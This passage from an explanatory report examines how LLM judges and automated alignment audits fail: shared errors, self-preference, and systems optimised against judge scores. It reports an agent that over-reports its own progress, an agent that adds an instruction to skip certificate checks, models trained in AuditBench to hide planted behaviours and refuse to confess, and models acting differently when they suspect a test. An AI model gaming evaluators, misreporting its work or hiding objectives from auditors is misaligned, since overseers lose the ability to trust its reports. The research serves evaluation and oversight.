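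The last row of the table is the most worrying because it covers strong recent judges from three companies. They were right on about 92% of the pairs but shared many of their remaining errors. Some of those errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If two judges each make real mistakes on 5% of pairs, independently, and 3% of the labels are wrong, the wrong labels alone will produce a correlation of about 0.33 between the judges' measured errors. Wrong labels matter less for weak judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber them. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation for their ten weaker judges, but the effect could be larger for strong judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) audited its answer key for a set of numerical estimation questions. Removing the suspicious items, 5.5% of the total,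 changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%, which suggests that wrong labels weren't the main reason the models erred together.

Even an accurate average correlation can understate how often every judge fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other, about 3% of each. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted far fewer, even when only one language model per provider was included. The counts are small, but this is the same problem as the invisible failures in the capture-recapture example. Two judges could also have a low overall correlation and still both miss every skipped identity check, if those failures are rare enough in the test set.

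### Self-preference

A judge may also favour an answer because it wrote that answer, which is called *self-preference*. A judge with a shared error, by contrast, accepts a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake, whoever wrote the answer. Replacing the judge with a different model always removes self-preference in the strict sense, but it removes a shared error only if the new model doesn't make that mistake.

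Early studies often failed to separate a model's bias towards its own writing from other reasons for preferring it. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models judging news summaries favoured their own, and linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. But a model might prefer its own summaries because they are better, so later studies looked at cases where the judge's own answer was known to be worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still isn't enough to isolate the bias. A judge that answered a question wrongly is likely to find the question hard, and may therefore vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

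One way to measure a judge's self-preference is to compare how often it votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, but its self-preference was only 20 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the subtraction reduced the figure from 31% to −5 points, meaning that it was slightly less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models'.

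Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments in this way, using 37,448 queries. Only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant, and the correction removed about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. But self-preference remained significant for 7 of 11 models on a set of general-knowledge questions, and the Qwen2.5 models showed it fairly consistently.

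The correction may remove too much. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that another model's wrong answer often closely resembles the judge's own. When it does, a judge that favours its own style or reasoning will favour that answer too, so the subtraction would hide some real self-preference. The part that the correction removes also still harms anyone relying on the judge, because a verdict for a wrong answer is wrong whether or not Qwen2.5-72B is favouring itself.

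*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of judges with little self-preference but poor accuracy. Engineers labelled every step in 300 solutions that five models wrote for engineering problems. A panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the steps that an automatic comparison with the correct solution couldn't match. When the researchers dropped the judge from the same family as the model that wrote a solution, that model's score changed by at most 0.006, no more than when they dropped one of the other judges. But excluding solutions by Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest model, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw.

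These percentages don't apply to all incorrect steps, because the panel reviewed only those left over from automatic matching, in only some of the solutions. Many would also have been hard to notice by reading. Of the 178 incorrect steps the engineers found in solutions with correct final answers, 175 were calculation slips. Still, a team that tested this panel only for self-preference would have rated it well.

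### Choosing an addition by its errors

The most useful figure for choosing a second evaluator is the share of the first one's misses that it catches. The shop can measure this by running every candidate on the same probes. In this example, the first judge catches 60 of 100 planted faults:

| Candidate | Faults caught alone | Caught among the 40 that the first judge missed | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
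| Larger model from another company | 66 | 8 | 68 |
| Script that reads the logs | 50 | 36 | 96 |

The script is the better addition, even though the larger model evaluates better overall. The shop should make this comparison for each failure class and subtract the rate at which each candidate flags the correct originals.

That subtraction matters because a low error correlation doesn't by itself make a judge useful, since even a judge that tosses a coin makes errors unrelated to anyone else's. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier judges raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 on one benchmark, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies. They write in their introduction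 that mixing gave the highest accuracy of the combinations tested, but this is true only of their second benchmark, where the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three strong judges 68.0%. The small models were right on only about two thirds of the pairs, so much of their independence may have been noise.

Evidence is mixed on whether using a judge from another model family reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt did. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) and three judges from Google (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear family effect either. When Gull and colleagues replaced their panel with three judges from families outside those being tested,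 the accuracy of its step-by-step marking barely changed. A judge from a different family is worth testing, especially since it rules out strict self-preference, but the shop shouldn't assume that it will make different mistakes.

Whether a panel of judges helps depends partly on what it is compared with. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than every one of its members. Kohli's panel matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted the best one. More sophisticated voting didn't help much. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even when Kohli gave the methods access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues built a tool that uses 100 labelled examples to choose between majority voting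 and three alternatives. On eight outside datasets, it chose majority voting every time. In the clinical study of planted faults, pooling six judges also added little. Combining their majority verdict with a rule-based checker helped more.

Code can complement a language model as an evaluator because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Gull and colleagues used a program that recalculates the arithmetic shown in a solution. Engineers reviewed 189 of its flags and confirmed 171 as real slips, which readers easily overlook. But the program can't check whether a solution applies the right rule. When the researchers planted 60 misstated rules that left every number unchanged, their automatic checks flagged none, and each of the four language models they tried labelled at most about a third as errors. Combining the code with the language models would still have left many of these errors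 undetected.

The target must also be unable to alter the evidence that the check uses. Mahran points out that a log the model can't write to adds an independent source, while asking the model to explain itself in text it already controls does not. If the refund agent writes its own entries in the identity log, a script that reads the log may only confirm the agent's false account.

Gull and colleagues also compared human engineers with a panel of three outside language models at checking the templates that generate the engineering problems. After revisions, the panel passed 147 templates, but 15 of these were then rejected by most of the engineers assigned to them. The engineers also rejected the planted defects in all 60 readings, though every defect was a wrong number or sign, and the engineers had worked an example by hand before seeing the solution. Few teams could do that much work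 on every output, but they could do it on a sample.

People also share errors, though apparently fewer than models do. Kohli's formula gave human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A person also adds little if they read only what the judge reads. For example, a colleague who sees only the refund agent's closing message can't tell that the agent skipped an identity check, and neither can the judge.

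Once the shop has two evaluators, it can have people review the transcripts on which the evaluators disagree, since at least one verdict on each must be wrong. This efficiently finds failures that only one evaluator misses. The failures that both miss are all among the transcripts that both passed, so people also need to read a random sample of those. If they check 200 against the logs and find no failures, then by the rule of three they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate among the transcripts both passed is below 1.5%, however strongly the evaluators' errors are related.

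## What happens when a system is improved against the evaluator's scores

When developers fix only the failures that an evaluator flags, the remaining failures are increasingly ones it can't detect. In the earlier example, a team stopped its agent from inventing facts. The agent improved, but every remaining failure was a skipped step, which the evaluator couldn't detect, so the evaluator's average sensitivity fell from 60% to zero even though nobody had changed it.

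### How selection fills a blind spot

The skipped steps in that example merely persisted, but unseen failures can also become more common. Suppose the shop's judge gives slow conversations lower scores, and identity checks slow them down. An agent that skips more checks will then score higher, and developers who keep the higher-scoring version will choose it without knowing why it scored higher. Even a failure that doesn't affect the score can become more common by chance, because nothing in the process removes it.

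How much of a gain is real depends on how the candidate versions differ. Write each version's score as its true quality u plus a bias b, the amount by which the judge overrates it. If u and b are independent and normally distributed across versions, the real share of the gain from picking high scorers is, on average,

Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(b))

The judge becomes a worse guide as the agent gets better, even if the judge's biases never change. Early versions might have a standard deviation of 4 points in quality and 2 in bias, which makes 80% of the gain real (4²/(4² + 2²) = 16/20). After the developers have made the obvious improvements, the standard deviation in quality might be only 1 point while bias stays at 2, so only 20% of any further gain is real (1²/(1² + 2²) = 1/5).

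True quality can also fall if the changes that raise the evaluator's scores make the output worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in 2022 for reward models, which are models trained to predict human ratings. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

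*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which Roesner and Kohno tested an agent that rewrites both its own instructions and the procedure it uses to improve them. Some tasks in a tampered benchmark involved websites with self-signed security certificates. In response, the agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary held-out tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Presumably the instruction persisted because the clean benchmark didn't penalise it.

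### Errors that persuade other judges

Zhou measured this effect in a language model that trained on its own verdicts. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the answer key only to audit the results.

On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy against the hidden key was 21% before training and 20% after.

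The model was both student and judge, so it might simply have become a more lenient judge. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the new answers to 128 of the problems. It accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65% before training. The number of wrong answers was about the same, so the errors themselves had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were tidy but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than before, so the increase wasn't due to length, which often impresses judges.

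Zhou also repeated the training using the answer key instead of the judge to assign rewards. The judge's pass rate was then not inflated, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not the training method.

Other models accepted the new errors too. In the table, discrimination is a judge's sensitivity to wrong answers minus its false-alarm rate. The figures come from one of the three runs.

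| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

These judges were poor from the start, and training against one of them made all of them worse, including two from other companies that had no part in the training. By the end, they were close to having a blind spot for the model's errors. Using the three-family panel's verdict as the reward didn't prevent this either.

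The size of the gap between 94% and 20% depends heavily on the set-up. Zhou made the model answer in a short format without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. If A is the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − A)F − AM

The gap can't exceed 1 − A, so it must be small when a model is usually right. When Zhou let models reason first, their accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and training produced gaps of only 9 to 13 points. No gap appeared on a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered truthfully.

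But a small gap doesn't mean the judge has improved. In one run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small mainly because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. Today's best models would get nearly all of these maths problems right, so the result matters most for tasks that they still often fail and that have no answer key.

Zhou found that a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. When this procedure supplied the reward during training, the share of wrong answers accepted stayed at zero. The procedure requires that a program be able to compare the judge's answer with the target's.

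### An audit that shares the judge's bias

A shop could audit the improved agent on fresh transcripts that nobody used during development. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyze which problems this fixes. They start with a loop in which no proposed change affects the agent's true quality, and each version's score is that quality plus independent random noise. The loop keeps a change whenever the new version beats the best score so far. With 99 proposals, it will keep 4.2 useless changes on average, and the final score will exceed the original by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise.

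For a pass rate of 90% measured on 100 transcripts, one standard deviation is 3 points, so the shop would see a gain of about 7.5 points even though the system had not improved. The expected gain in an audit on new transcripts is zero, which is correct. In practice the shop would probably test every version on the same transcripts, which makes the errors similar from version to version and the false gain smaller.

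New transcripts don't help when the error belongs to the grader. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suppose that the audit's grader shares a fraction λ (lambda) of the development judge's bias. A grader with unrelated errors has λ = 0, and the same judge used in the same way has λ = 1. Their Proposition 2 states that, on average,

audited gain = true gain + λ × growth in bias

Suppose the changes raise the agent's true score by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raise the judge's bias in its favour by 0.20. The development judge's score will rise by 0.22, even without lucky selection. If the audit grader has λ = 0.8, its score will rise by 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.18. The shop's audit, which uses a different grader and unseen transcripts, will seem to confirm most of the improvement, but the real gain is only a ninth of the audited one.

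The shop can't work out λ from these two figures, because many combinations produce them:

| True gain | Growth in the judge's bias | λ | Development gain | Audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.875 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the agent has become much worse. To find out which row is correct, the shop needs a third measurement whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as the log of identity checks. If the gain measured from the log and payment records is 0.02, then λ = (0.18 − 0.02) / (0.22 − 0.02) = 0.8.

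Zhou's hidden answer key allows the same calculation for real judges. An audit using Llama would have shown a gain of about 5 points when the true change was slightly negative, which gives a λ of roughly 0.3. λ is about 0.6 for Gemma, 0.8 for Qwen3 14B and nearly 1 for Qwen3 8B. These are rough values from one run, but they suggest that changing the model family reduced the shared bias much more than changing the model's size did.

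A low λ means that an audit doesn't exaggerate the total gain much, but the grader may still be unable to find the remaining failures. After training, Llama accepted more of the wrong answers but fewer of the right ones (65%, down from 75%). These changes partly cancelled out in its overall pass rate, which helped keep its λ low even though it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by then.

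The proposition is mathematically little more than subtraction. It assumes that both graders use the same scale and that the shared part of the bias is a fixed proportion. It also covers the opposite case, where falling bias makes an audit understate the gain.

A robotics study by Wang, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, shows how demanding tests can fail together. The system kept a change to a robot's skills only if it passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Many changes passed, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator counted a reach as successful once the robot arrived at a spherical boundary around the object, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on it. More fresh scenes wouldn't have exposed this if the evaluator had applied the same definition to all of them.

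### What self-improvement studies check

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how often researchers run suitable audits. They searched for papers on *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system's improvements are supposed to help it improve further, and found 114 in which researchers had run such a loop and tested the result. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursively self-improving.

In 54 of the 90 (60%), the researchers tested the result on tasks they hadn't used for any selection. Another 27 had an evaluation beyond the development tasks, but used it to choose the best version, kept only part of it separate, or didn't say. Only 20 of the 90 ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results.

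The 60% is probably too high, because the AI assistant that did the first round of coding tended to credit too many papers with an audit on unused tasks. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers. Another reader then settled 177 disagreements without knowing which codes came from the person, and sided with the person in 174 of them. The assistant's codes matched the final ones in 81% of cells. Among the 29 sampled papers that stayed in the study, the assistant credited 66% with an audit on unused tasks, while the final figure was 41%.

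For the 22 sampled papers that called their own system recursively self-improving, the final figure was 45%. With so few papers, the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 65%, so the sample alone doesn't rule out 60%. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng revised their coding rules after seeing the disagreements, recoded everything, and still found that papers outside the sample were credited with independent evaluation more often than those inside it. Most of those other codes never had an individual human review, and nobody would have known that the assistant was generous without the second coder.

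An audit on unused tasks still needs a grader. Of the 90 studies, 65 worked in areas such as coding or maths, and most of these used executable tests or reference answers. The other 25 included open-ended outputs, where a shared bias is harder to avoid. Of these 25, one used only human raters, 4 used only a judge model, 15 used a mixture and 5 had no audit. Some of the mixtures included the system's own evaluator.

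Only 26 of the 90 studies report both development scores and an audit in a form that lets readers compare them. In 22 of those, a development gain carried over only partly or not at all. In one case, the version with the highest development score, 92.8, stayed within a point of the original system on outside tests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng warn against treating these cases as a failure rate. A few concern baselines or rejected versions instead of the proposed method, and researchers who notice a gap may be more likely to publish both numbers. Still, a team that has only the development score has little reason to assume that its gain would fully carry over.

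### Evaluators that change with the system

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own judge, rubric or tests, so scores from different rounds can't be compared directly. Suppose the shop lets its agent's improvement loop edit the rubric, and the loop drops an item on which the agent often lost marks. The average score rises from 80 to 86. If the shop rescores last month's transcripts with the new rubric and also gets 86, the agent hasn't improved.

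Rescoring a fixed set of old outputs takes little effort and reveals this kind of drift, but it can't show whether the new rubric is better than the old one. The shop needs cases with known verdicts to determine that. Eight of the 14 studies reported no fixed outside reference for changes to the evaluator.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that evolves its evaluators along with its agents, tests each replacement evaluator against fixed labels before adopting it. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, this makes the evaluators comparable but doesn't establish the quality of the work they grade. The panels that scored the system's final writers and proof-writers included its own evolved grader. Without that grader, the evolved proof-writer scored 4.03 and a human-designed one scored 4.08, so the evolved proof-writer's apparent lead disappeared. Reporting results with and without the system's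 own grader is an easy precaution, although the remaining graders may share some of its bias.

In a system called MASS, one model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser. One of the two outside judges was a model that had generated the tasks. The judges' assessments showed gains, but a different type of check, running the code on two benchmarks, showed flat results.

### Judges built into the systems they rank

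A target can also adapt to a judge because developers build the judge into it. This has become common in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, where many systems now find documents and have a language model write an answer from them. Developers can use an LLM judge to rank these systems on a leaderboard, but they can also use one inside a system to choose which documents it reads or which examples it trains on.

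Dietz stresses in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that using an LLM judge to improve a system often produces real improvements. UMBRELA is an LLM judge that rates how relevant a document is to a query. When researchers used it to reorder the documents found by several systems in a 2024 competition, human assessors rated the new order higher. The problem arises if UMBRELA also ranks the competing systems. Dietz compares this to defining relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine.

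Dietz argues that this turns into a spiral. Researchers validate a judge against human ratings of existing systems, most of which don't contain a judge. A good result encourages developers to build the judge into new systems, which the validation doesn't cover. Changing the judge's prompt or adding more judges helps only temporarily, because developers can build those into their systems too.

The best-known numbers on this come from an experiment by Clarke and Dietz, which *DoGMaTiQ* describes. They began with 75 systems that both people and an automatic judge had ranked. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.89, which means, ignoring ties, that they put about 94% of pairs in the same order. Among the top 20 systems, the correlation was only 0.51, or about 75% of pairs. Many of the 75 systems were easy to tell apart, which inflated the overall correlation.

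That drop is a serious problem for ranking the best systems, but it doesn't prove that those systems had adapted to the judge. Top systems are usually close in quality, so any noisy measure, including a second group of people, would agree less on their order. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare systems that use the judge internally with systems of similar human-rated quality that don't. Dietz's paper is an argument and reports no new experiment of this kind.

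*DoGMaTiQ* offers some evidence that developers can limit the problem. It uses source documents instead of the model's memory to generate lists of facts that a good answer should contain. In its tests, this grounding, combined with a different model family, resisted a system designed to exploit circular evaluation. Its rankings also matched the human-based ones about as closely when the comparison included only high-priority systems.

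The correlation depended heavily on which rankings were used for comparison, however. Rankings based on *DoGMaTiQ*'s facts had a correlation of 0.73 with rankings based on facts that people wrote, but only 0.51 with rankings for which people also decided which facts each answer contained. Using the same automatic procedure to make those decisions for both rankings would raise the agreement between them without making either more accurate.

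Dietz recommends collecting fresh human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle, arguing that developers can't embed human judgment in a system in the same way. This argument is only partly right, because developers can train on human judgments once they have them. The protection comes from collecting the judgments after the systems are finished, as Dietz recommends.

### Putting an outside check into the loop

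*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that drive self-improvement, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. It observes that the strongest demonstrated improvements used signals near the top. This observation fits the results from Zhou's experiment with the answer key, but it is a broad reading of a very mixed literature, and tasks that a program can check may also be easier to improve on.

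Where no proof checker exists, developers can give the judge a reference answer to compare with the target's answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) gave judges reference answers from people or stronger models, then used the judges' verdicts for self-improvement. The resulting models did clearly better than models trained with judges that had no references. But the benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, also use LLM judges, so the gain could reflect biases shared by the training and benchmark judges.

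*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes another method, in which two AI systems argue against each other to convince a judge. Its experiments suggest that this can reduce how much a system learns to please the judge instead of doing the task. An opponent can point out a fault that the judge would otherwise miss. But if neither the opponent nor the judge can see the log of identity checks, a debate can't settle whether the agent made a check.

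An evaluator that reads such records itself avoids that problem. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. Simulated visitors responded to features of the site, such as the number of steps in the form and the size of the page. A network barrier kept the agent out of the system that recorded signups, so it couldn't look up the count or tamper with it. In each of six rounds the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. Park and Choi ran three kinds of evaluator three times each, starting from about 33 signups:

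| Basis for the decision | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Average signups at the peak | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model's reading of the files and changes | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
| The signup count | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement every time, so its reports were useless for choosing between changes. In one run, it raised signups from 33 to 104 with three good changes, then lost 13 signups by adding things like a customer testimonial, which web designers often recommend. The judge in the middle row had instructions to be critical and a warning about decorative additions. It still accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, though the banner reduced signups by 23.

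The evaluator in the last row was guaranteed a perfect record because it kept a change exactly when the signup count rose, and Park and Choi used the same count to decide which changes were helpful. The judge kept 40% of the unhelpful changes and 63% of the helpful ones. With only 18 decisions, chance could easily produce that difference, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the judge had any ability to tell helpful changes from unhelpful ones.

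Park and Choi then gave the agent a task in which success meant meeting five written requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes. Its errors on the signup task therefore seem to come from missing information, since the files don't show how these visitors will react to a testimonial. In the signup task, the evaluator that read the count had also given the agent the figures after each decision. When Park and Choi withheld the figures and told the agent only whether the evaluator had kept its change, the final average was 110 signups, close to the 113 with full information. This suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes rather than from giving the agent the figures.

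This is a preliminary draft that covers one agent and one main task, and it uses a formula in place of real customers. Park and Choi also changed their definition of a false success after registering it. The original definition counted only changes that had no effect. None of the evaluators would have made an error under that definition, because every unhelpful change the evaluators kept did harm. The new definition is more sensible, but a larger study should set it in advance.

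An outside record also has blind spots. At one point the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and signups rose by 7. The evaluator that read the signup count had to treat this as progress. The judge had rejected such a change because it would let in unverified accounts, a reasonable objection that the count can't reflect. If a developer improves the site against that count for long enough, the remaining failures will be concentrated in things it doesn't measure, such as whether the people signing up are real.

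## Testing audits in which AI models examine AI models

Before releasing a model, AI companies try to find out whether it will deceive users, exceed its permissions or sabotage its work. People can't write and read enough test conversations to cover all of this, so companies give much of the job to other models. Researchers call this automated *alignment auditing*. Any of the auditing models can have blind spots, not only the one that does the judging.

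### How an automated audit works

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, describes an audit of Claude Mythos Preview. People wrote roughly 1,150 scenario descriptions, and Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions based on them. In each session, an *investigator* model acts out a scenario by writing the target's instructions, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target calls. It can also write the start of the target's reply, or rewind the conversation and try something else. A separate judge model then scores the target's behaviour on about 30 scales. In other audits, a model writes the scenarios as well.

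Suppose the shop audits its refund agent this way, and the agent skips identity checks only for customers who say they work for the shop. A session produces a correct flag only if the scenario includes such a customer, the agent then skips the check, and the judge recognises the fault. If a is the share of scenarios with such a customer, b the share of those in which the agent misbehaves, and s the judge's sensitivity, then

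expected flags in n sessions = n × a × b × s

With 1,000 sessions, a = 2%, b = 30% and s = 50%, the shop can expect three flags and has a 5% chance of seeing none. If nobody thought to write a scenario about an employee, a is zero and the audit will find nothing, however good the judge is. The agent might also suspect a test, perhaps because the made-up tool results contradict each other. If that halves b, the chance of seeing no flags rises from 5% to 22%.

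When an audit finds no sign of a behaviour, the behaviour may not exist, the audit may never have provoked it, or the judge may not have recognised it. Better judges help only in the last case. People can check whether the audit could have provoked the behaviour by reading the scenarios, but only if they have some idea of what would trigger it.

Models behave differently in real audits when they suspect they are being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites a test in which Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising an evaluation. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse.

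### Models trained to hide something

Planting faults in single transcripts tests only the judge. To test a whole audit, researchers train a model to have a known bad behaviour, then see whether auditors who don't know about the behaviour can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. This suggests that access matters a lot, but the evidence is limited because the study used one model and only one team had the lower level of access.

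People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 targets for it. Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

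The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained them again not to confess, using one of two methods. The first trained the models only on examples of not confessing. The second, KTO, also penalised confessions, and produced models that revealed less. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

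The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

| Investigator's tools | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
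| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies that the tool begins and the target finishes | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus internal changes meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

In the three successful conditions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often wrote none, and in two thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, it never used the tool.

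These percentages don't measure false accusations, because every target had a planted behaviour and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. An auditor that never spoke to its targets, but always guessed flattery, deference, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, could be right about 4 of the 14 behaviours, or 29%. Haiku evidently wasn't doing that, since with chat alone it identified deference in only 17 of 64 runs. Still, the benchmark would be more informative if it included some models with nothing planted in them, for the same reason that tests of judges need the correct originals.

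### What the auditors missed

Some audits failed because the investigator never provoked the behaviour. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. Haiku rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, since it only appears when the investigator claims that job. When a tool made two of these models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Haiku followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

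In other runs, the investigator had the evidence but misread it. In one case, the target became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier test conversations described exactly this, but investigators mistook it for flattery. With the models that faked programming solutions, a tool for reading the target's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigators still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

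The summaries came from Petri, an open-source auditing tool from researchers at Anthropic that works much like the audit described above. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with 106 standard scenarios per target and gave Haiku the 50 transcripts that Petri's scores ranked as most concerning or bizarre. For deference, the summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 of 64, because Petri's long conversations elicited the behaviour. But for a behaviour in which models withhold information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37 of 64. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of these investigators asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so the summaries directed investigators towards topics Petri had already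 covered.

The ranking can also introduce a blind spot. If Petri gives low scores to transcripts that show some kind of fault, those transcripts don't make the top 50 and the investigator never reads them. A company has the same problem if its staff read only the highest-scoring transcripts from an audit.

In one of the paper's two showcase results, a tool for reading a model's internal activity raised detection of hostility to AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16 runs. This wasn't a held-out test, because the target was one of 12 models that the researchers had used while developing their tools. The other showcase result, about Anthropic researchers, doesn't have this problem.

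### Are planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones?

There are good reasons to think planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. The narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and readable part of a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a problem that emerges gradually in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their best tool, asking a model to continue raw text, also benefits from how they planted the behaviours. It worked 87% of the time on models trained on 40,000 documents describing their own fault and given the weaker training against confession. A model with a naturally occurring fault would have no such documents to recall.

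Planted behaviours could also be harder to find. The researchers trained these models not to admit to their behaviours, whereas a model that learned to flatter users because people rewarded flattery was not taught to hide it. AuditBench doesn't show which effect is larger, but it does show how much the method of planting matters. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

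So a developer can't take a detection rate from AuditBench and apply it to a new model. AuditBench is more useful for comparing tools, though a tool that does better than another on easy models can do worse on hard ones. The AI investigator is also a small model from 2025 with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do much better. I would give more weight to the kinds of mistakes it made than to how often it made them.

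### Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5.5

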